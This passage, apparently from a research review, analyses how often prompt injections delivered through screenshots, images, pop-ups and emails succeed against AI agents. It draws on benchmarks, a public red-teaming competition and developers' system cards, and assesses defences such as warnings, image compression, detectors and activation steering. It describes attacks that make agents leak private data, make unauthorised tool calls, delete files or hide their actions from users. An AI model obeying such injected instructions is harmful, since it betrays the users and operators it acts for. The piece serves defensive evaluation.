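| InternVL3-38B | 77.51% | 93.78% | 49–81% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 70.33% | 90.91% | 28–70% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.38% | 95.69% | 54–87% |
| GLM-4.6V | 84.69% | 98.09% | 55–88% |

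Even the stricter rate doesn't measure completed actions. In the web, desktop and phone tasks, the model gives the screen coordinates where it would click, and the attack counts as successful if that point falls inside the forged element. The researchers didn't check whether a click took place or changed anything. In one web case, a predicted click in the text box of a forged form counted as a full success, with no evidence that the agent would have gone on to send any data. The 42.58% is therefore the share of desktop cases in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave coordinates inside the attacker's button.

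A model can also accept the attacker's instruction but fail to carry it out. In one desktop case, a forged dialog asked the agent to authorise access to a database. The agent wrote that it would click the button, but gave coordinates outside it. Only this error prevented the authorisation, so the case counts towards the semantic compromise rate but not the attack success rate.

But the semantic compromise rate also includes agents that abandoned the task, got stuck in a loop or broke the required output format, and some of these agents may never have adopted the attacker's goal. With no attack, the models completed 84% of the original tasks on average, so some of the disruption could be ordinary failure. GPT-5 scored the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 290 of 300 sampled cases, but most of the disagreements were over whether a response should score 1 or 3. The true share of desktop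 cases in which Claude's intent changed is therefore probably between the two figures.

The agents' instructions also favoured the attacker. By default, the researchers told desktop agents to trust on-screen prompts and told document agents to comply with administrative notices, so an agent that obeyed a forged notice was partly obeying its operator. When the researchers repeated the tests with neutral instructions, which also told agents not to prioritise on-screen messages, the average attack success rate fell only from 55.20% to 50.60%. Claude's desktop rate fell to 37.32%, while Llama's rose from 14.35% to 35.89%, for reasons the researchers don't explain.

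### A leaked detail and an exact tool call

Chen, Tsai and colleagues measured attack success at two later points, using the same 100 document images, each paired with an ordinary question from the user. In the first experiment, the model's instructions contained an invented person's private details, such as a health condition, and told the model not to reveal them. The attack succeeded if a chosen detail appeared in the model's output. In the second, the model had a tool it was supposed to call only if the user's request required it. The attack succeeded if the model called that tool with exactly the arguments the attacker specified.

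| Model | Private detail revealed | Exact tool call | Best earlier image attack, private detail | Best earlier image attack, tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% | 0% | 18% |

The two main columns differ in consequence as well as difficulty. A detail revealed in a reply usually reaches only the user, so the attacker still needs a way to get it out, whereas a tool call needs to pass only one permission check to have an outside effect. The 47% is therefore more relevant to an operator worried about payments or deleted files, although the 90% for Claude Opus 4.7 is more alarming.

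As in the OpenClaw tests, these figures are for a persistent attacker. The researchers allowed up to 1,600 queries per case and counted the case as a success if any query worked. With a single unrevised attempt, the new method produced the exact tool call in 4% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 6% on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the two more resistant models, most of the 47% therefore came from revising the attack in response to the model's behaviour.

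To make those revisions, an attacker needs access to the same model and a good idea of what the user will ask. When the researchers moved finished attacks to a different document and asked a different question, the success rate for tool calls fell from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks prepared against Claude Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These lower rates are closer to what an attacker could expect when sending a picture to a stranger, but they are still high for actions the user didn't request.

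The image was also part of the user's message in every test of the commercial models. Chen, Tsai and colleagues expect their attack to be weaker when the image arrives as a tool result, but they didn't test that case.

### Attempted and completed attacks

A tool call is often only one step of an attack. To steal a document, an agent may have to find the file, open it and upload it. *VPI-BENCH* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lets agents carry out such sequences in a test environment. It places malicious instructions in pop-ups, emails and chat messages on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and Messenger. Of the 306 cases, 219 are for agents that can control an entire computer and 87 for agents limited to a browser. The files are fake, but the agents can really upload, change or delete them.

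An attack counted as attempted if the agent did anything towards the malicious task, and as completed if the agent carried out every necessary step. Three language models read the agent's log and voted on both outcomes. On 100 logs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the vote matched their labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion. Each cell below gives the attempted rate, then the completed rate.

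| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 48% / 32% | 59% / 37% | 19% / 17% | 59% / 46% | 38% / 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, whole computer | 6% / 4% | 18% / 12% | 1% / 0% | 54% / 51% | 46% / 45% |
| GPT-5, browser | 100% / 96% | 100% / 84% | 100% / 96% | 80% / 77% | 57% / 50% |
| GPT-4o, browser | 100% / 88% | 100% / 84% | 95% / 49% | 67% / 60% | 45% / 40% |
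| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 96% | 23% / 17% | 42% / 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 100% / 96% | 100% / 84% | 95% / 84% | 87% / 73% | 57% / 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, browser | 100% / 74% | 98% / 86% | 100% / 88% | 63% / 53% | 50% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser | 100% / 79% | 100% / 75% | 100% / 82% | 80% / 70% | 57% / 42% |

The gap between attempt and completion rates can reflect a model's lack of skill. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate screens, attempted the malicious task in 79% of cases on Amazon but completed none because it couldn't carry out the steps. Its completion rate alone would make it look safe, but a more capable model with the same tendency to obey would have done real damage.

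An incomplete attack can still do damage. More than half of the cases combined a data leak with an unauthorised change, such as uploading a file and then deleting it. If the agent uploaded the file and stopped, the attack counted as incomplete even though the attacker had the file. The actual rate of harm is therefore between the completed rate and the attempted rate.

The user's request made a large difference. On the email site, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 97% of cases when the user asked for replies to emails, and in 17% when the user asked for a summary. Replying involves sending a message, so an injected request to send one looks less out of place.

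The 100% rates should be read with some caution. Each browser agent faced only 19 cases on Amazon, run three times each, and all used the same request to buy cheap glasses. The instructions appeared on the screen but were also in the page's code, which browser agents can read as text. DeepSeek-V3 can't process images, yet it attempted every attack on the three sites that used pop-ups. These rates measure how browser agents respond to a malicious page, but not how much the visual part contributed.

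Cao and colleagues attribute the whole-computer agents' lower rates to Anthropic's training and an extra layer of protection in its software. Training can't explain why Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved so differently in the two set-ups, because the model was the same in both. The extra layer might explain it, but the malicious tasks also differed, involving local files in one set-up and Google Drive in the other. On Messenger, the whole-computer agent completed more attacks than the browser agent, 46% against 17%, despite the extra layer.

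### Completed and hidden from the user

A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan used the strictest definition of success. In most of its scenarios, the agent had to perform the harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final message. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. Of their 271,588 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

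In 18 of the 41 scenarios, an agent used tools such as email or home controls. In 15 it wrote code, and in eight it worked from screenshots. The published rates leave out four scenarios from a pilot round. Software checked whether the agent had made the specified call, run the command or clicked the right element. In most scenarios a language model also graded the agent's final message. In one example, the agent had to mark an urgent email about a contract as read and then omit it from a summary for the user.

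Among the 13 models, attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). The rates were 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks succeeded notably less often against the Claude and GPT models than against the rest. Overall, the success rate was highest in tool use (4.82%), followed by screenshots (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with a rate of 16.2% in the screenshot scenarios.

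These figures are considerably lower because an attack counts as successful only if the model also conceals it in its final message. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also passed the check on the final message. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of the harmful actions passed, which implies that it performed the action in about 2% of attempts, about four times its 0.5% success rate.

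The rates also depend on counting every attempt, including quick trials that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 submitted attacks, 12.8% succeeded. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection. This is partly justified, because participants could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also had the vendors' filters turned off, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. But an average over 464 people of varying skill isn't an upper bound on what the best of them could do, and the secrecy requirement also lowers the figures.

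Participants kept finding new attacks at a roughly constant rate. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, notes that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, so even a 0.5% success rate could matter. That is true if many of those inputs contain attacks, but the competition measured how often a deliberate attack works and did not estimate how many emails or web pages contain one.

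### Why the rates can't be compared

Several models appear in more than one of these studies, with wildly different results. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed between 47% and 96% of the attacks on Cao and colleagues' websites, and had a rate of 8.5% in the competition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.0% in the competition and between 31% and 58% in the tests by Cui and colleagues. The model's resistance didn't change by a factor of 50 between studies. The studies counted different things:

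| Study | What counts as success | What may still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, semantic compromise | The message redirects or disrupts the task | The agent may do nothing the attacker wants |
| Cui and colleagues, attack success | A predicted click on the forged element, or an altered answer | Nobody has checked that the click happens |
| Chen, Tsai and colleagues, private detail | The detail appears in the output | The attacker may never see it |
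| Chen, Tsai and colleagues, tool call | The model produces the exact call | The harness may block it |
| Cao and colleagues, attempted | Any step towards the malicious task | The agent may fail at a later step |
| Cao and colleagues, completed | Every step of the task, in a test environment | A real system may have stricter permissions |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Usually the specified action and a final message that hides it | A real system may have filters or approval steps |

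Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* when success rates can legitimately be compared. They write mainly about jailbreaks, but their reasoning also applies to prompt injection. A success rate estimates an underlying probability, and two estimates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. Even if both figures were accurate, the comparison would not show which drug works better.

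To know which probability a rate estimates, a reader needs the definition of success, the range of attacks and goals, and the conditions, including what the attacker knows. A reader also needs to know how the study combined repeated attempts. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt works in a particular case, and suppose that attempts are independent. Then:

success rate per attempt = average of *p* over all cases

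success rate within K attempts = average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^K over all cases

The competition's main figures are success rates per attempt, while those of Chen, Tsai and colleagues are success rates within K attempts, with K up to 1,600. One can't be converted into the other without knowing how *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, varies between cases. Suppose that every attempt against model A has a 1% chance of success, while attempts against model B always succeed in one case out of 100 and never in the others. Both models have a success rate of 1% per attempt, but within 1,600 attempts the rate is almost 100% for model A and still 1% for model B.

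Real models seem to be somewhere in between. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios, but this happened in only 35%. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, although part of the difference could be because participants didn't spread their attempts evenly.

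Even when two studies measure the same thing, their measurements have to be accurate. A judge that is wrong in 2% to 5% of cases, like the one Cao and colleagues used, makes little difference to a success rate of 90% but would make a rate of 0.5% meaningless. The competition could report such low rates because, in nearly every scenario, software checked for the harmful action without any judgement involved.

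The choice of attacks matters just as much. As one comparison, Chen, Tsai and colleagues recreated Cao and colleagues' style of attack. It never got Claude Opus 4.7 to make the chosen tool call, and it worked in 9% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the original study, similar instructions succeeded against browser agents in most cases on the shopping and news sites. The later models may be more resistant, but the later tests also used unrelated requests, required an exact tool call and put the instruction only in an image. The two sets of figures don't show which of these differences explains the lower success rates.

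Comparisons within one study are safer, especially when every model faces the same attacks. After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the least resistant, since its 45% rate was lower than those of Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Claude Opus 4.5's first place therefore looks solid, but which model comes last depends on the test. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, though there were only 44 of them.

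### Tests of models that have been replaced

All the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in these four studies now have successors. Cao and colleagues' results are the most dated, since most are for models such as Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o, though GPT-5 was added later. The competition tested the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cui and colleagues published in October 2026 but used GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, all older than the models that Chen, Tsai and colleagues had tested a month earlier. Even those are no longer the newest, since Motwani's study of agents' memories used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra.

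Newer models aren't always more resistant to attack. As a whole-computer agent on the imitation Amazon site, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 32% of the attacks, while its predecessor completed 4%. Google's newer model was more resistant, with Gemini 3 Pro failing in 16% of the repeated competition attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the competition's models, resistance had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with general ability, as measured by a test of scientific knowledge.

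Old attacks also become less informative as developers learn about them. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers adapt to their targets. CAISI helped to analyse the competition. Gray Swan planned to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios and models. Gray Swan also gave each participating AI company the attacks on that company's models, to help it train better defences. If a later model resists those attacks, its developer may have fixed a general weakness, or may only have taught the model to recognise the examples.

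## What do AI developers report about their current models?

Developers test their newer models themselves and usually publish the results in a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and safety released with it. A developer can attack a model before its release and switch off the product's safeguards to see how well the model resists without them. Outsiders can rarely do either. But the developer also picks the tests and decides which results to publish.

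Even these figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, only seven weeks after Claude Opus 5.5. (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.) The detailed figures for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are therefore at least a few months old.

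### Releases in autumn 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test the company published. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the slightly stronger claim that the model is "more resistant than Opus 5".

Anthropic also warns in the card that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow at least some malicious instructions. When users themselves made malicious requests in agent settings, it refused less often than any other model in the comparison. This matters for prompt injection because a model that mistakes an injected instruction for its user's can still refuse it as harmful.

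The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 followed in October. Pogorelec (2026) reports an improvement for this model too in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. That fits Motwani's tests of agents' memories, in which Haiku 5.5 was the most resistant model when there was no defence.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports OpenAI's tests of the model with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. When the malicious instructions were in third-party content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

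OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so these attacks may resemble ones from the model's training. For its jailbreak tests, the company generated half of the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training, but it describes no such precaution for the injection tests.

Another of OpenAI's tests amounts to prompt injection, although the company reports it under alignment. An agent with a browsing task finds a simulated message board filled with instructions to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised this scenario to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% isn't an ordinary failure rate, but it is far higher than the 3.77% that the same model scored against GPT-Red.

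### Claude Opus 5 on three surfaces

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 between June and September. The model's system card lists separate results for three surfaces (kinds of environment in which an agent works). The table shows the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Surface | Scenarios | Attempts at each | Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios breached |
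|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | None | 0.56% | 13 |
| Coding | 40 | 200 | Probes | 0.18% | 4 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | None | 0.54% | 1 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | Probes | 0.25% | 1 |
| Browser | 129 | 10 | None | 3.70% | 11 |
| Browser | 129 | 10 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 |

Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

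The coding and computer use tests used Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that learns to improve its attacks. In the coding test, Shade developed its attacks against earlier models, then used them on Opus 5 in the same scenarios. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 itself might do better. Earlier system cards also included results from a programme that paid people to attack the newest model directly, but Anthropic was still setting up such a programme for Opus 5.

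In other ways these tests favour the attacker. Shade worked directly on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and that every attempt increases the chance of detection.

Images played some part in these tests, but it is hard to tell how much because Anthropic doesn't separate injections that arrived as pictures from those that arrived as text. In the browser test, the agent encountered the attacks in screenshots or when reading the page, and in the computer-use test it worked with a graphical interface. Anthropic also doesn't mention uploaded photographs or attacks optimised for images, such as those that Chen, Tsai and colleagues developed.

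The probes protected some models less in computer use than in coding. They reduced the share of successful attempts on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking by 70% in coding, but by only 28% in computer use. An instruction in a screenshot may be harder to flag than one in a text file, though these results can't confirm this.

A model that resists attacks on one surface may not resist them on another. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. But in the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios with Mythos 5 and only nine with Claude Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 was more resistant in computer use, where 0.82% of attempts succeeded, compared with 2.25% for Sonnet 5.

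Extended thinking doesn't have a consistent effect either. With Opus 4.8, it reduced the share of successful attempts from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. Operators choosing a model therefore need results for the surface and settings they will use.

### The change since February

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that within 200 attempts the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's computer-use test has 14 scenarios.

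| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 11 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

This is a large improvement in well under a year, and the biggest step came with Opus 5. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 together, so that step is the more reliable one. The comparison with Opus 4.6 assumes that the scenarios and the attacker stayed much the same between cards. (Opus 4.8 did slightly worse with safeguards than without them by one measure, which with 14 scenarios is probably chance.)

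### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

In three of the 14 scenarios, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.178 and *k* = 200, the chance that every attempt in a scenario fails would be less than 1 in 10^17.

The formula also overestimates the other results. The table includes Claude Opus 4.5, whose results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

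| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

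As in the public competition, the main reason is that some scenarios are much harder to breach than others. If the three scenarios that no attack breached on Opus 4.6 were impossible to breach, the average chance of a breach in the other 11 was about 23% per attempt.

Attempts on the same scenario may also be similar, so if one fails, the next is more likely to fail too. But if the attacker learns from each failure, *p* rises over successive attempts.

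Opus 5's computer-use result is the extreme case. Its 0.54% success rate over Shade's 2,800 attempts amounts to 15 successes, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The rate was therefore 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average doesn't describe any of them. If a company's agent does work that resembles the weak scenario, an attacker with ten independent attempts at 7.5% would succeed more than half the time, whereas even 200 attempts might all fail if the work resembles the other 13.

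A scenario that survives 200 attempts may still be vulnerable. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, 200 independent attempts would all fail about 82% of the time. Surviving 200 attempts might be good enough for an assistant that only a few colleagues can reach, but one that reads email from the public could face many more.

### What zero in 129 scenarios means

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* opens with the most striking result in the card, that attacks succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. The opening doesn't mention auto mode. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of those scenarios, or 15 with extended thinking off.

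With auto mode, two other models also matched or nearly matched Opus 5's zero. The number of scenarios breached fell from 71 to zero on Mythos 5 and from 81 to one on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, so the safeguards clearly prevented most of the breaches on those two models. Opus 5 relied on the safeguards less because its breach rate was already much lower without them.

Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products. Cowork always uses the probes, even when auto mode is off. A user who leaves auto mode off therefore has more protection than in the "no safeguards" test, but less than in the test with a result of zero. Anthropic gives no browser result for the probes without auto mode.

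Finding no breaches in 129 scenarios still limits how common breaches are likely to be. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations in which attackers target browser agents, and ten attempts of this kind would breach a share *q* of those situations, the chance of finding no breach would be (1 − *q*)^129. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 2.3%, so under that assumption we can conclude with 95% confidence that *q* is below about 2.3%. (Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives a quick approximation.) Anthropic also found no breaches with extended thinking off, but it used the same 129 scenarios, so that result doesn't double the sample.

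That limit applies to ten attempts per scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, all 1,290 attempts in the test would still fail more than a quarter of the time. With 200 attempts per scenario, as in the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker would be expected to breach about 23 of the 129 scenarios.

The assumption of a random sample is harder to defend, because Anthropic curated the scenarios, whereas attackers look for situations that the developer didn't think of. Testing 129 scenarios can show that few are vulnerable, but an attacker needs only one that works and can keep trying until they find it.

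Professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks. Anthropic calls the evaluation adaptive but doesn't say whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks with auto mode on. If they couldn't, the score of zero shows only that auto mode stops attacks written to deceive the model, which is a weaker result than stopping attacks also written to get past auto mode. These results also don't include how often auto mode blocks harmless actions, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would score zero too.

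In OpenAI's test with two planted services that Astra was not supposed to attack, the model never attacked them. OpenAI cautions that this "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in the real world, because the test covered only those two services during unusually hard hacking problems.

### One benchmark in two system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI report results on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan built it with the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers, following the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The version that Anthropic used has 28 new scenarios, in which participants looked for attacks that would make agents do irreversible harm, such as stealing or destroying data, compromising a system or making unintended payments. The benchmark contains selected attacks that worked on several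 models, and developers run these against new models.

The table gives the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI used 1,810 from the first quarter and April.

| Model | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
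| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of attacks. The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that OpenAI's larger set was harder, at least for Sol. If Opus 5's rate rose in the same proportion as Sol's, it would be 2.7%, still well below Astra's. Astra also ran with safeguards and the Claude models ran without them, which should have favoured OpenAI. Anthropic's lead over Astra is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

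On a single attempt, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against Sol. One attempt against Sol was thus more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

OpenAI's own tests rank the three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order from Gray Swan's benchmark, where Luna was the least resistant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. These differences are small and may not reflect real differences in resistance. Choosing Luna for its resistance to GPT-Red could therefore be a serious mistake.

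Gray Swan's benchmark also consists of fixed attacks, and Anthropic warns that good results against known attacks can give a false sense of security.

### Gaps in what companies publish

OpenAI gives less detail than Anthropic about where its models are vulnerable. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card didn't separate attack success rates by surface. The Gray Swan result in its Astra card is an average over coding, computer use and tool use, so it doesn't show whether an agent that reads screens is at greater risk than one that reads files.

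OpenAI has also stopped reporting a prompt injection test called "Connectors" and another for search and function calling, because recent models do almost perfectly on them. Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason. Dropping a test that no longer distinguishes between models is sensible, but it makes progress across releases harder to follow.

Google DeepMind described how it tests Gemini against indirect prompt injection in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025), so those results don't apply to Gemini 4. Anthropic ran Gray Swan's benchmark on the more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro, but cautions that the result isn't directly comparable with the other results because the benchmark includes attacks that participants developed against that model.

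## Can the model be kept from obeying the injection?

There are several ways to stop an injected instruction from taking effect. Anthropic's probes flag suspicious tool results. An operator can also warn the model, alter an image before the model receives it, or extract the image's text for inspection. A developer can train the model to resist injections or adjust its internal calculations as it runs. None of these methods changes what the agent's tools can do, so if the model obeys anyway, only checks outside the model can stop the action.

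### Warnings, blurring and extracted text

In September 2026 Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried seven simple defences against their own attack. With each defence in place, they reran the attack using images they had already optimised to make a model produce a chosen tool call. The table shows how often the model still made the exact call.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
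| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to call tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy image compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Extracted text, unfiltered but marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

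No defence brought the attack success rate close to zero on all three models. The researchers didn't adapt their attacks to the defences, so the figures may overstate how well the defences work. Almost any change to the input can weaken a finished attack. On GPT-5.5, just moving the attacks to a different document and question weakened them more than the warning about image text did. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the warning weakened them far more than the move did, so it probably helped there.

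A warning changes only the text around the untrusted content, and it can backfire. In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added a general warning about prompt injection to Kimi-Audio, a small open audio model. The share of injected instructions the model followed rose from 13% to 28%, and its accuracy on the user's questions fell from 46% to 8%. The same warning helped a different model with images. The researchers suspect that warnings sometimes draw a model's attention to the injection.

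Compression and shrinking make injected words harder to read, so they help least with a model that reads faint text well. When the injected words barely stood out from the page, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the attacker's call in 77% of cases, and the other two models never did. Blurring an image can also destroy details the user needs, as can adding noise to a recording. Lu and colleagues blocked every attack on recordings by adding noise, but accuracy on recordings with no injection fell from 66% to 41%. Trail of Bits showed that shrinking an image can reveal hidden text, so adding a resizing step could give attackers a new way to attack.

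Lu and colleagues also had an image-editing model erase the injected text. This stopped every attack on images with almost no loss of accuracy, but it took about 13 seconds per image and more than nine minutes per video.

Text extraction gave the most consistent reductions in the trial by Chen, Tsai and colleagues. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, transcribed the words in each image, and the main model received the transcript along with the picture. Marking the whole transcript as untrusted, with suspected injections left in, helped more than deleting them. Deletion may have helped less because the picture still contained the injection. Withholding the picture would solve that problem, but the model would lose everything in it except the words.

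Transcribing the text in an image does not stop attacks that use computed pixel changes, because these contain no words. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) proposes masking the image tokens that seem to carry such an attack, and notes that researchers have paid far less attention to defending images than text. *AVERT* (2026) tests another defence of this kind on four open models. It scored above 98 out of 100 on each model, on a measure that combines resistance to attack with accuracy on ordinary tasks. The attackers in those tests knew the model but not the defence.

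### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate program, often a small model, that inspects content before the agent acts on it and flags any attack it finds. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested several detectors on imitations of ten websites. They added pop-ups that looked like routine notices, such as a request to sign in again. Each pop-up's button led to a fake login page, a request for permissions or a file download, but the destination appeared only in the page's code, not on the screen.

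Several defences had stopped nearly all of the more explicit pop-ups from Cao and colleagues' study. Three detectors never raised an alarm for the disguised ones. The best defence against these, SnapGuard, reduced the attack success rate from 92% to 24% for agents that work only from screenshots. But most of its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, which has little to do with whether a pop-up is malicious. When an AI attacker could use feedback from the defence to revise each page for up to ten rounds, the success rate against SnapGuard rose to 78%.

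Across all the defences in the study, including warnings, revised attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs. The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model against which roughly nine in ten pop-ups succeeded with no defence, so the attacks would probably succeed less often against a more resistant model. But the detectors' failure to detect the pop-ups does not depend on the agent's model.

The researchers then retrained one detector on their own attack pages. It stopped every attack, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for screenshot agents and from 1% to 77% for agents that also read the page's elements. If one pop-up in 1,000 were malicious, a detector with the 39% rate would block about 390 harmless ones for every attack it caught. The perfect score against attacks is also a best case, because the detector had trained on the same kind of page and no attacker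 revised the pages to get past it.

### Steering the model's internal state

As a model processes its input, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues recorded these while small open models followed either the user's instruction or an injected one. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations alone which instruction the model was following. In most layers, the probe was almost always right.

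The probe also gives a direction in which to push the model. Let *a* be an activation and *w* the probe's weights, which point towards obeying the attacker. Steering moves the activation the opposite way:

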